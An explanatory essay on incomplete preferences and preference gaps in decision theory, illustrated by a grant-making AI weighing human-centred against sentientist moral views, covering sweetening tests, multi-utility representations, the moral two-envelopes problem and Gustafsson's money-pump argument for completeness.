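# Incomplete preferences and trammelling in agents that treat moral theories as incomparable

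## Preference gaps, indifference and expected utility

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards the two as equally good. Economists and philosophers have discussed since the 1940s whether a rational agent may have such gaps. Their stock examples are careers and works of art, but moral theories can produce gaps too. Suppose an agent takes seriously both a human-centred view, on which only human interests count (or count in a way that animal interests do not), and a sentientist view, on which the interests of every being that can feel count. If there is no way to convert one theory's verdicts into the other's units, the agent may have such a gap between helping some people and helping a great many animals.

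Such an agent faces two dangers. Its preference gaps may lead it, through a series of choices that each look reasonable, to a result worse than one it could have had. Its earlier choices may also restrict what it may permissibly do later, an effect known as trammelling, until it acts like an agent with no gaps. Both dangers matter for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a design that relies on preference gaps to make AI systems willingly shut down when someone presses a button. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) argues that agents with gaps need not choose badly.

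### Four ways two options can stand

Decision theorists usually define other preference relations in terms of one, "at least as preferable as". An agent prefers option X to option Y if it finds X at least as preferable as Y, but not Y at least as preferable as X. It is indifferent if it finds each at least as preferable as the other. If it finds neither at least as preferable as the other, it has what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a preferential gap.

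Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out preference gaps. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as preferable as Y, and Y is at least as preferable as Z, then X is at least as preferable as Z.

How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, in which case completeness holds automatically, since an agent with a budget will choose some way to use it. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains choice. An agent can then choose X over Y without having judged X better, so completeness is a substantive requirement. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility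 theory, even as a standard for ideal agents (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

Gustafsson points out that an agent can have complete preferences without having ranked every possible pair of options. It needs only a procedure that returns a ranking whenever it compares two options, just as a calculator computes sums on request instead of storing them all. The fact that no finite mind has ranked every pair is therefore not a good argument against completeness. An agent has a preference gap, in the sense that matters here, when it compares two options and still reaches no ranking.

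### The sweetening test

Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an agent prefers neither a health grant H nor an animal grant S to the other. Let H+ be a sweetening of H, which means the same grant made a little better. If the agent is indifferent between H and S, it should prefer H+ to S, just as it prefers H+ to H. If it doesn't, it has a gap between H and S. The test also works with a souring, which is a slightly worse version of an option, such as H−. An indifferent agent should prefer S to H−, so an agent that doesn't has a gap.

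The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued for this by comparing a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either. Ruth Chang named this the "Small Improvement Argument", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions about preferences to the 1950s.

Not everyone accepts the argument's conclusion about value. Perhaps one career really is better and we cannot tell which. John Broome attributes the difficulty in comparing them to vagueness in "better than", while Chang holds that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The theory of choice over time can leave much of this dispute open, because its problems arise from an agent having no preference between two options and still having none after one is slightly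 improved. Only the first reading could make a practical difference. An agent that believes there is a hidden fact about which option is better, and by how much, could assign probabilities to the possible answers and rank the options by expected value, leaving no gap in its preferences.

Gustafsson counts a pair as a gap only if it stays unranked after at least some souring. If even the smallest change produces a preference, he treats the agent as indifferent. He also assumes that this tolerance is symmetrical, so a gap that survives some souring of H also survives some souring of S.

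### What completeness buys

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how much follows once completeness joins three other conditions. Their theorem concerns lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The axioms, in words, are these:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: its rankings chain together, as described above.
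- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as preferable as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option C.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if a single utility function *u* represents its preferences, meaning that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to derive utilities from preferences over three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok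 must have 4. Both scales are correct, because the preferences fix the relative distances between utilities but neither the zero point nor the unit. So when two moral theories each come with a utility function, a score of 10 on one need not represent the same amount of value as a score of 10 on the other.

### The grant-making example

Suppose an AI system allocates grants and scores every option twice, first by the human-centred view and then by the sentientist view, each on its own scale. H is a human health grant, and S is a grant that helps many small animals. H scores 10 on the sentientist view as well, because that view counts people too.

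Under the unanimity ranking, the AI prefers X to Y when every moral theory it considers ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks X higher. If every theory gives the two options equal scores, the AI is indifferent. If one theory ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher, it has a preference gap.

| Option | Scores (human-centred, sentientist) | The AI prefers it to | The AI has a gap between it and |
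|---|---|---|---|
| H+ | (11, 11) | H, H− | S+, S, S− |
| H | (10, 10) | H− | S+, S, S− |
| H− | (9, 9) | none | S+, S, S− |
| S+ | (0, 110) | S, S− | H+, H, H− |
| S | (0, 100) | S− | H+, H, H− |
| S− | (0, 90) | none | H+, H, H− |

The AI ranks six of the fifteen pairs, each made up of two versions of the same grant. The other nine pairs are preference gaps. H and S pass the sweetening test in both directions, because the AI does not prefer H+ to S or S+ to H.

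No single utility function fits these preferences. Such a function would have to assign equal utility to any two options between which the AI has no preference, because unequal utilities would imply a preference that the AI lacks. The AI has no preference between H and S, so *u*(H) = *u*(S). It has none between H+ and S, so *u*(H+) = *u*(S), and therefore *u*(H+) = *u*(H). But the AI prefers H+ to H, which requires *u*(H+) > *u*(H), a contradiction. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give the same proof with pizza toppings, and note that it applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third.

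The unanimity ranking is strict and, in this example, lopsided. A health grant ten times as good, at (100, 100), would beat S, but no animal grant that scores 0 on the human-centred view could beat H, however many animals it helped. Lederman, who uses a similar two-dimensional ranking in which a consumer trades apples against oranges, concedes that treating every trade-off as a preference gap is implausible for many applications, and then relaxes this assumption. The relaxation is easiest to understand once several utility functions replace the single one.

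### Many utility functions in place of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern already suspected that a theory without completeness was possible. They wrote that it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", and left it there. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied the details. An earlier draft from 2002, under the pen name Manolo, states the main theorem as follows. Keep transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, drop completeness, and assume that the set of possible prizes is mathematically well behaved (a compact metric space, which covers any finite list of outcomes). Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

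*p* is at least as preferable as *q* if and only if E*ₚ*(*u*) ≥ E*_q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*,

where E*ₚ*(*u*) is the expected value of *u* under lottery *p*. An agent with gaps thus resembles a committee that acts only on unanimous votes. The grant-making AI, if it extends its ranking to lotteries in this way, is a committee of two, with the human-centred score *h* and the sentientist score *s* as its members. If the agent's beliefs are unsettled as well as its values, the committee's members become pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function.

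The set is not quite unique, because adding weighted sums of its members, with no negative weights, changes no ranking. Whenever *h* and *s* agree, every such sum agrees with them. So an AI that consults only the two moral theories has exactly the same preferences as one that also consults every possible compromise between them.

This suggests softening the ranking by having the AI consult only compromises of the form *h* + *ws*, with the weight *w* between 0.05 and 0.5. All nine gaps in the table remain, but an animal grant that scores (0, 220) now beats H because it comes out ahead at every weight in the range. If the range is narrowed to between 0.10 and 0.12, the gap between H and S remains, but H+ beats S. A smaller sweetening of H, to (10.1, 10.1), would still leave a gap. The width of the range therefore determines how much an option can improve before the gap closes.

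When the range shrinks to one positive weight, the AI has a completion, which is a complete ranking that keeps all its existing preferences and fills the gaps. Completions can disagree sharply. With *w* = 1, even S− (90) beats H+ (22), but with *w* = 1/20, even H− (9.45) beats S+ (5.5). Both completions respect all six of the AI's original preferences. The human-centred score alone does not, since it rates both S and S+ at 0, although the AI prefers S+. Many decision theorists who do not require completeness still require that a completion exist, and the AI easily meets this weaker requirement. As Manolo stresses, however, nobody can recover the original preferences from one completion, because it does not show where the agent was undecided.

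### Choosing over time

The difficulties start when the AI goes from comparing options to choosing more than once. A decision tree maps the choices an agent may face, with a node for each choice and a branch for each option. A plan specifies what to choose at every node the agent might reach while following it. A plan is dominated if the agent prefers the result of another plan it could have followed.

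*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* uses a two-step decision tree that also applies to the grants. On Monday the AI provisionally awards its one grant to H or to S. On Tuesday the applicant it turned down submits a slightly worse proposal, and the AI may keep Monday's award or switch. The AI knows this in advance.

| Plan | Result | Scores | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose H, then keep it | H | (10, 10) | No |
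| Choose H, then switch | S− | (0, 90) | Yes, by choosing and keeping S |
| Choose S, then keep it | S | (0, 100) | No |
| Choose S, then switch | H− | (9, 9) | Yes, by choosing and keeping H |

In the second plan, the AI picks H over S on Monday and S− over H on Tuesday, with no preference between the options either time. It never picks an option it disprefers to the available alternative, yet it ends up with S− when it could have had S, which is better for animals and no worse for people. If the AI were instead indifferent between H and S, it would prefer H to S− and keep H on Tuesday.

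The AI could easily avoid dominated plans in this tree by always following the sentientist score when the two theories disagree. It would choose S on Monday and keep it on Tuesday. But it would then act on a complete ranking, and its preference gap between H and S would not affect anything it did. This leaves open whether such an agent can choose well over time and still keep its gaps.

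## Why human-centred and sentientist views may have no common scale

If the grant-making AI could find the right exchange rate between its two sets of scores, it could add up one total for each grant and pick the highest, leaving no gap in its preferences. Philosophers call finding such a rate intertheoretic comparison. The most general doubt about it is the "arbitrary unit" argument, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out and then disputes.

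As the holiday example showed, a theory's ranking of lotteries doesn't fix the unit of its scores. If a theory is only that ranking, no fact could make any exchange rate between the human-centred and sentientist scores correct. Yet whether H or S ranks higher depends on that rate.

Assigning probabilities to the two theories does not put them on a common scale. Even if the AI thinks each theory is 50% likely to be true, it can't compare the grants by expected value without knowing whether the 10 points by which H leads on the human-centred view are worth more or less than the 90 points by which S leads on the sentientist view.

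### Being unsure and being a pluralist

Two different agents could be in this position. One believes that a single theory is true but doesn't know which. The other is a pluralist who thinks both theories describe things that matter, and doesn't think either value reduces to the other.

Uncertainty between moral theories does not by itself make them incomparable, as MacAskill illustrates with two characters. Abel is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both matter, but he is certain how to weigh them if both do. He can use the same weighting to compare the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only achievement matters. Beth has the same doubts, but is certain that pleasure and achievement are absolutely incomparable if both matter. MacAskill considers it reasonable for her to treat the two single-value theories as incomparable too. An AI unsure whether animals matter morally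 might be in either position.

If an agent is unsure which moral theory is right, a good enough argument could make one theory almost certain, and the lack of a common scale would then matter very little. A pluralist has no such question to settle. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described its choice between causes in both ways. It treated moral outlooks as competing guesses about how to do the most good, and also as the outlooks of different people, who might still disagree about animals after any amount of learning and reflection.

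A morally uncertain agent and a pluralist may behave alike. MacAskill (2014) notes in *Normative Uncertainty* that someone who is unsure whether knowledge has value, and who maximizes expected value, looks much like someone who is sure that it has some value. But the unsure agent can explain its weights, because they are its degrees of belief. A pluralist who gives animals 40% of the weight needs some other reason for choosing 40% over 60%. MacAskill makes this objection to Robert Nozick's pluralism about decision theories, and it applies equally to a pluralist about moral theories who wants to compare them, but not to one who leaves them incomparable and so needs no weights.

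### A grant-maker that rejects a common currency

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) divides its money between outlooks it calls worldviews. One prioritizes measurable gains in human wellbeing, often among the world's poorest people, and another extends moral concern to animals. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes worldviews as "often incommensurable", with no obvious shared scale, and rejects using the value of saving a human life today as a common currency. It describes the disagreement as being about "what kind of thing matters at all". An outlook built on reciprocity and social bonds, it argues, differs in kind from one that adds up welfare across all sentient beings, and someone who counts human and animal suffering equally may, in other people's eyes, miss what is distinctively bad about human suffering.

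Coefficient Giving therefore allocates money largely by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximize impact by any single standard. It calls its position on incomparability controversial and does not claim it is obviously correct.

Open Philanthropy's practice of dividing its money between worldviews is only weak evidence that they lack a common scale, because each worldview also offers a limited number of excellent opportunities. In 2016 Open Philanthropy guessed that, for causes such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. When returns fall that steeply, an organisation with a common scale might still fund both worldviews. The claim of incomparability therefore has to rest on the philosophical argument, which has a serious opponent.

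### Human welfare as a shared unit

Sentientists care about people too, so one could try to line up the two theories' scales using the value of a human life, on which both seem to agree.

MacAskill makes this case with two forms of utilitarianism that share an account of welfare and differ only in whose welfare counts. On the broader theory, an animal's life has half the value of a human's. A world of 100 humans scores 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves the score at 100 on the humans-only theory but raises it to 500 on the broader one. Someone who moved from the narrower theory to the broader one would naturally think that the world held more value than they had realised. The obvious alternative is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on both. That would cut the value of the 100 humans to 20 on the broader theory, although the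 two theories agree completely about people.

MacAskill concludes that the arbitrary unit argument proves too much, because it would rule out even this comparison. He thinks its mistake is to treat a theory as a bare ranking, when a theory also includes an account of why things have value. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) likewise bases comparisons on the content of theories, including their justifications for assigning value as they do. As MacAskill reports it, Tarsney's view is that theories that recognise the same category of reasons should agree on the strength of those reasons unless something explains a difference. MacAskill is sympathetic to the aim but objects that this view assumes an agent must have beliefs about how theories compare, which a sceptic denies.

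The reasons behind a theory can also undermine the shared unit. Another of MacAskill's characters, Thomas, at first believes that human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because humans are rational as well as sentient. He later decides that the two are equally valuable. He might have concluded that rationality adds nothing, which would make human welfare worth a tenth of what he thought, or that animals are rational in the relevant sense, which would make animal welfare worth ten times what he thought. Both routes lead to the same ranking of options, but ten times as much is at stake on the second, and human welfare keeps its old value only on that route.

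A shared unit works when people matter for the same reason under both views and the human-centred view only counts fewer beings. It is much less secure when the human-centred view is based on dignity, rationality or special ties between people, since these may have no weight under the sentientist view.

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, gives two possible grounds for holding a human-centred view. Some people distrust explicit estimates of animals' moral weight and fall back on conventional views. Others base moral standing on something besides consciousness, such as special obligations to humans. He sees little room for a third ground, confidence that animals aren't conscious, because he knows of no evidence that could justify it. But a shared human unit would work best for views based on this third ground.

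MacAskill further replies that, on his account, choice-worthiness (how much reason there is to choose an option) is a quantity that exists independently of any theory, rather like mass. Each rescaling of sentientism is then a separate theory, and an agent should divide its belief among them, giving more to those that value people roughly as much as the human-centred view does. This replaces the missing comparison with ordinary uncertainty. But the reply depends on a theory-independent scale of value, and an agent that doubts there is one has no reason to accept the result.

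### The two-envelopes problem

Even an agent willing to compare the theories must decide which value to hold fixed, and the choice can reverse its conclusions. This can happen, for example, when the agent thinks an animal's welfare is equally likely to count for 0.01 or 1 times as much as a human's.

- With the human value fixed at 1, an animal is worth 0.01 or 1, so its expected weight is (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505.
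- With the animal value fixed at 1, a human is worth 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. An animal is then worth 1/50.5 of a human, or about 0.02.

If the AI can give the same benefit to one person or to ten animals, the first calculation favours the animals by about 5 to 1, and the second favours the person by about 5 to 1. The two calculations disagree for any number of animals between 2 and 50 per person.

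The moral two-envelopes problem is named after a puzzle about money. One envelope holds twice as much as another, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to hold half or double your amount, which averages 1.25 times what you have, so you should switch. After switching, the same reasoning tells you to switch back. Reducing Suffering, the website of the writer Brian Tomasik, has a moral version with two elephants and one human. If all animals count equally, helping the elephants does twice as much good as helping the human; if animals count in proportion to brain size, it does half as much. If you think these two views are equally likely, then whichever group you plan to help, helping the other looks 1.25 times as good.

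Ackermans (2025) traces some versions of the money puzzle to a unit of measurement that varies but that the argument treats as fixed. "The amount in your envelope" is a larger sum if you hold the fuller envelope, so multiples of it are not comparable across the two cases. Counting in pounds fixes this. The same diagnosis fits the moral version, but there is no agreed fixed unit for measuring moral value.

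A short calculation shows what the choice of unit hides. Let a human be worth *k* times as much if animals have the low weight as if they have the high one. Dividing the expected value of an animal by the expected value of a human gives

expected animal weight = (0.01*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1).

Fixing the human value means setting *k* = 1, which gives 0.505. Fixing the animal value means setting *k* = 100, which gives 0.02. Setting *k* = 10 gives 0.1. The two methods match Thomas's two routes to equality. They are therefore two answers to the original question of how much is at stake on each theory, and we cannot choose between them by arithmetic.

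Karnofsky had the same problem comparing chickens with humans. He considered an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken counts for at least 1% as much as a human, and a human-centred view, on which it counts for nothing. If the unit is the value of a human, a 10% chance that the animal-inclusive view is right gives chickens at least 0.1% of a human's weight, enough in his judgement to direct a great deal of money to them. If the unit is the value of a chicken, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centred view, so a 10% chance that the human-centred view is right has almost the same effect as certainty that it is. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive, because it implies that more is at stake in the world if animals count, but he saw no clear principle for choosing between the units.

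Michael St. Jules offers such a principle in an in-depth discussion cited by Shiller (2024) in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*. St. Jules argues that we know directly how bad our own suffering feels, and we value that experience whatever its underlying nature, so discovering how the brain produces pain would not make pain matter less. We understand animal suffering only as something more or less like ours. The value of human experience should therefore stay fixed, and doubts about chickens are factual doubts about how much of the same thing occurs in them. St. Jules adds that chickens may have no moral weight at all, in which case a calculation with the chicken as its unit would divide by zero.

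This is a good answer to uncertainty about what chickens feel. St. Jules accepts the odd consequence that humans and intelligent aliens who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whom to help, because each group would use its own experience as the unit. The division by zero counts against using chickens as the unit, but doesn't show that people have the same value on both theories.

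Human experience provides a common unit for part of the disagreement. The argument helps less with the human-centred views that Karnofsky describes, which may still share no unit with sentientist views. Someone who bases moral standing on special obligations can agree with a sentientist about everything a chicken feels and still deny that the chicken matters much, so there is no factual doubt to resolve. St. Jules leaves open how to compare theories such as Kant's, which ties moral standing to rationality, with rival theories that extend rights to animals. He also finds the same problem within human life. If a pleasure is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as the satisfaction of some preference, each again looks 1.25 times as important when the other is the unit. For such cases he suggests using each reference point in turn, then combining the results with a method that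 does not compare theories, such as a "moral parliament" in which theories have delegates.

### How wide the gap is

An agent can make some comparisons without picking a single exchange rate. If it uses a range of animal weights, as in the softened version of the unanimity ranking, its gap is bounded, because it can rank two options when the difference in benefit is large enough. MacAskill calls this "mild" incomparability and finds views of this sort reasonably plausible. Under "radical" incomparability, the gap is unlimited, so no difference in benefit is large enough to decide the ranking.

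Suppose the AI can give the same improvement in welfare either to 1,000 people or to some number of animals.

| Animals helped | Weights from 0.01 to 1 | Weights from 0 to 1 | No limit on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Prefers helping people | Prefers helping people | Gap |
| 10,000 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 1 million | Prefers helping animals | Gap | Gap |
| 1 billion | Prefers helping animals | Gap | Gap |

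With weights from 0.01 to 1, the gap runs from 1,000 to 100,000 animals. The break-even point is about 1,980 animals under one answer to the two-envelopes problem and about 50,500 under the other, and both are inside the gap. An agent with a bounded gap can therefore admit that it cannot choose between those answers and still act on whatever they agree about.

The middle column of weights corresponds to the AI's unanimity ranking if the sentientist view gives equal weight to equal benefits. Because that view counts people too, both theories favour a large enough benefit to people, so the gap is unlimited only on the other side. For the gap to be unlimited on both sides, the human-centred view must value something that the sentientist view does not recognise at all.

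When animals are very numerous, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the gap is bounded or unlimited. In 2016 Open Philanthropy cited an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy itself estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, and $100 buys 10,000. On these figures, the hen campaigns do more good if a hen-year is worth more than 1/10,000 of a human year. An agent whose weights run from 0.01 to 1 would find the campaigns at least 100 times better, so its gap would not affect this choice. The gap would matter only if the agent's range included weights of 1/10,000 or less, and larger numbers of animals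 would require still lower weights.

Only a lower limit of zero protects the human-centred view at every scale, but with that limit the AI could never prefer sparing a billion animals from severe suffering to sparing one person a headache. It would not be obliged to help the person, but it would be permitted to, however many animals suffered as a result. MacAskill regards radical incomparability as implausible, though not so implausible that an agent should give it no credence.

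A compromise option can settle some choices even when an agent admits a very wide range of exchange rates between the views. In a case from MacAskill's thesis, a doctor has one dose of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. She can cure the man, cure both chimpanzees, or split the dose, which leaves the man 99% healthy and each chimpanzee 50% healthy. If each full cure is worth 100, splitting scores 99 on the human-only view, where the best option scores 100, and 199 on the other view, where the best option scores 200. Splitting has the highest expected value as long as a point on either view is worth less than 99 points on the other. An agent that admitted every exchange rate within those limits would prefer to split the dose. An agent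 that set no limits on the exchange rate would have no preference, because each view ranks some other option above splitting.

A rule in the 2018 update also lets large differences count without a common unit. Open Philanthropy found it intuitively appealing to take an opportunity that is exceptionally good by one worldview's standards if doing so gives up only a modest, ordinary amount of good by another's. In its hypothetical example, cage-free reforms do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as the usual health charities, with a chicken-year valued at 0.5% of a human-year. A treatment for a rare disease then becomes available that is 1,000 times as good as the usual health charities. The treatment still does less than half as much good per dollar as the reforms, but the rule favours funding it. The rule compares each opportunity with what its own worldview normally offers, so an agent could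 follow it without knowing how much a chicken-year is worth relative to a human-year.

### Infectious incomparability

*The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (MacAskill 2013) argues that an agent cannot easily ignore radical incomparability, even if it finds the idea very unlikely. An expected value is a weighted sum, and if one term is undefined then so is the whole sum, however small that term's weight. Any credence in a theory on which two options are incomparable therefore threatens to make them incomparable overall. Even a possible conflict between incomparable values is enough, and since most important choices might involve one, almost all options become incomparable.

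Suppose an agent has 99.99% confidence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a theory on which benefits to different people can never be compared. It can either save a hundred lives or prevent another person's headache, which utilitarianism values at 1,000,000 and 1. The agent could try to accommodate the second theory by considering all its completions and preferring an option only if it has higher expected value on every one. But some completions value preventing the headache at a trillion and saving the lives at 1. Multiplied by 0.01%, that gives preventing the headache an advantage of about 100 million, which outweighs the advantage of about a million that saving the lives has under utilitarianism. Saving the lives has higher expected value on other completions, so the agent prefers neither option.

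MacAskill considers several solutions. The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed that an agent should choose an option over its rival if some theories favour it and none favour the rival, which would let the agent disregard theories that don't compare the two. But suppose one theory ranks only A above B, another only B above C, and a third only C above A, and each treats all other pairs as incomparable. Ross's principle then recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A. The agent could avoid this circle by choosing one way to fill in the incomparable theory's missing rankings and sticking to it, but that arbitrary choice would then determine everything the agent should do.

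The thesis changes the order of the steps so that the agent works out what each theory permits before combining them. Utilitarianism requires saving the lives, while the incomparable theory permits either option and has no effect on the result, so the agent saves the lives. The drawback, which MacAskill is prepared to accept, is that the agent's choices may still form a cycle from one decision to the next.

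*Moral Uncertainty* instead rescales the theories so that their scores have equal variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. This prevents any completion from gaining influence by using enormous numbers. In the example, with doing nothing as a third option, the completion most hostile to utilitarianism favours the headache by about as much as utilitarianism favours the lives. The agent therefore chooses the lives, because it is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism. Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that such methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

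These remedies work by stopping an improbable theory from overriding a probable one. They do much less for an AI that gives the human-centred and sentientist views equal credence, or that accepts both as irreducible values. MacAskill suggests that equal variance could be extended to incomparable values within a single theory, but this would simply rank options that the grant-making AI treats as incomparable. Over the six grants in the earlier table, equal variance gives the sentientist score a weight of about 0.111, and H narrowly beats S, 11.11 to 11.09. Adding a seventh grant that scores (100, 100) raises the weight to about 0.75, so S beats H by roughly 75 to 17, even though nothing about H or S has changed. Calculating the variance over every conceivable option would remove this dependence on which grants are available, but the AI would then have to decide which options count as conceivable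 and how much weight to give each one.

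## How a preference gap can lead to a sure loss

In the two-day grant tree, the AI could end up with a dominated result whichever grant it chose first. Two smaller trees make the mechanism easier to see. In one, the AI gives up something it already had, and in the other, it misses an improvement.

### Souring and sweetening

Suppose the AI holds H, the human health grant, and a partner organisation offers to swap it for S, the animal grant. If the AI accepts, the partner will then offer to swap S for H−, the slightly worse health grant. The AI knows about both offers in advance. As in the two-day tree, its preference gaps permit each swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with H− when it could have kept H, which both moral theories rank higher.

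An AI that accepts only strict improvements would avoid this loss by refusing S and keeping H, but the same rule can make it miss a gain. Suppose the partner's second offer is H+ instead of H−, and comes only if the AI has accepted S. The AI refuses S, never gets the second offer, and stays at H when it could have had H+. *Why Not Subagents?* bases its case against incomplete preferences on a decision tree of this kind.

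| Rule for each offer | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the offer is worse | Ends with H−, could have kept H | Ends with H+ |
| Accept only if the offer is better | Keeps H | Keeps H, could have had H+ |

Both rules are myopic, meaning that an agent following either one treats each offer as the last. An agent with foresight can instead use backward induction, predicting what it would choose later and working back to the present choice. If the AI were indifferent between H and S, it could predict its response to the second offer and so avoid the bad result in both trees. With a preference gap, it can't predict its second choice from its preferences, because they allow either answer.

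Losing something and missing a gain may not be equally serious. On the definition in *Money-Pump Arguments*, an agent is exploited only if it pays for something it could have kept by refusing every offer. This happens in the souring tree but not the sweetening tree. Gustafsson has a reason for not treating every missed gain as irrational. A trader could make an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, and take everything back, plus a fee, if the agent never stops. Even a perfect maximizer of expected utility must then either stop somewhere and miss a further gain, or lose everything.

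### Losses that preferences permit and losses they require

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if rationality permits every step but doesn't require all of them. The souring tree is non-forcing, since the AI could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. If it tossed a fair coin whenever it had a preference gap between its options, it would end up with H− one time in four.

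This also makes the souring tree a poor way to exploit anyone. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that the agent may accept the first swap and refuse the second, in which case the trader has only given up S for H. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore sets two standards. An agent is "unexploitable" if no forcing pump works on it, and "opportunistic" if no non-forcing pump does. The second standard also rules out permissible missed gains.

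Cyclic preferences are worse than preference gaps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the best-known money pump, it starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, then pays a small fee to get A back. This works only on a myopic agent, which doesn't consider its later trades. An agent with foresight sees that accepting B would lead it to pay for A, and it prefers C to A, so it stops at C.

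*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a version that the agent cannot avoid by planning ahead. The agent starts with A and is offered A− (A minus a small fee), then B, then C, getting each later offer only if it refuses the one before. At the third offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first is then a choice between A− and B. Since the agent prefers A to B by some margin, it also prefers A− to B if the fee is small enough, so it accepts A− and pays the fee. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Each choice follows from a strict preference, so the pump is forcing.

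### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson tries to construct a forcing pump against preference gaps too. He first argues that the AI must refuse the first swap in the souring tree, using four premises:

- Irrationality of Single Sourings: knowingly accepting both swaps is irrational, because the AI ends up with H− when it could have kept H.
- Rational Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
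- Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. By the second offer H is out of reach, so choosing H− over S is not irrational. The mistake must be the first swap.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the AI would have gone on to keep S.

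Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should not give up a sure option for a later choice that might leave it with a soured version of that option and could not give it anything it prefers to the original. A broader version also applies to the sweetening tree, where the AI should accept S because this might lead to H+ and could not lead to anything worse than H.

But an AI that follows the precaution rule is vulnerable to a new money pump. Let H−− be a health grant at (8, 8), which is worse than H−. The AI starts with H and receives up to four offers, each after the first only if it refused the previous one. The reasoning runs from the last offer to the first.

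| Offer in exchange for H | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Fourth: S− | Either. It has a gap between S− and H. |
| Third: S | Accept. Refusing might lead to S−, which is worse than S, and could not lead to anything it prefers to S. |
| Second: H−− | Either. It has a gap between H−− and S, which it would get by refusing. |
| First: H− | Accept. Refusing might lead to H−−, which is worse than H−, and could not lead to anything it prefers to H−. |

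The AI accepts H− at once, although it could have kept H by refusing all four offers. If the gap also remains when small payments are added, Gustafsson can extend the tree backwards until the AI pays a very large sum.

The full argument has ten premises, including the four above. Gustafsson also assumes that a gap survives some souring and that this tolerance is symmetrical, both explained earlier with the sweetening test. He further assumes that the agent uses backward induction at points it can reach without choosing irrationally, that the four-offer tree is possible, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could keep for free. The last premise, Preferential Invulnerability, is that if some possible situation, however unlikely, would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

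The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz raises a challenge to Rational Decomposition that closely fits the grant example. He suggests treating an agent with gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. The sentientist score ranks S above H, so the first swap seems permissible. The human-centred score ranks H− above S, so the second seems permissible too. But both scores rank H above H−, so the series is irrational even though neither choice is. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that this ignores foresight. Rabinowicz can repair the example by supposing that the AI wrongly expects to keep S. Gustafsson then relies on the main argument for Rational Decomposition, which is that if no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the series can't steer the agent away from it at any particular moment.

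### Whether lost options still matter

The argument depends heavily on Decision-Tree Separability. This principle lets Gustafsson place the fault in the first swap of the souring tree instead of the second, and his four-offer tree needs it again at the last offer. If the AI could count having already refused S as a reason against accepting S−, it would keep H. It could then safely refuse the earlier offers, and the pump would no longer force it to do anything.

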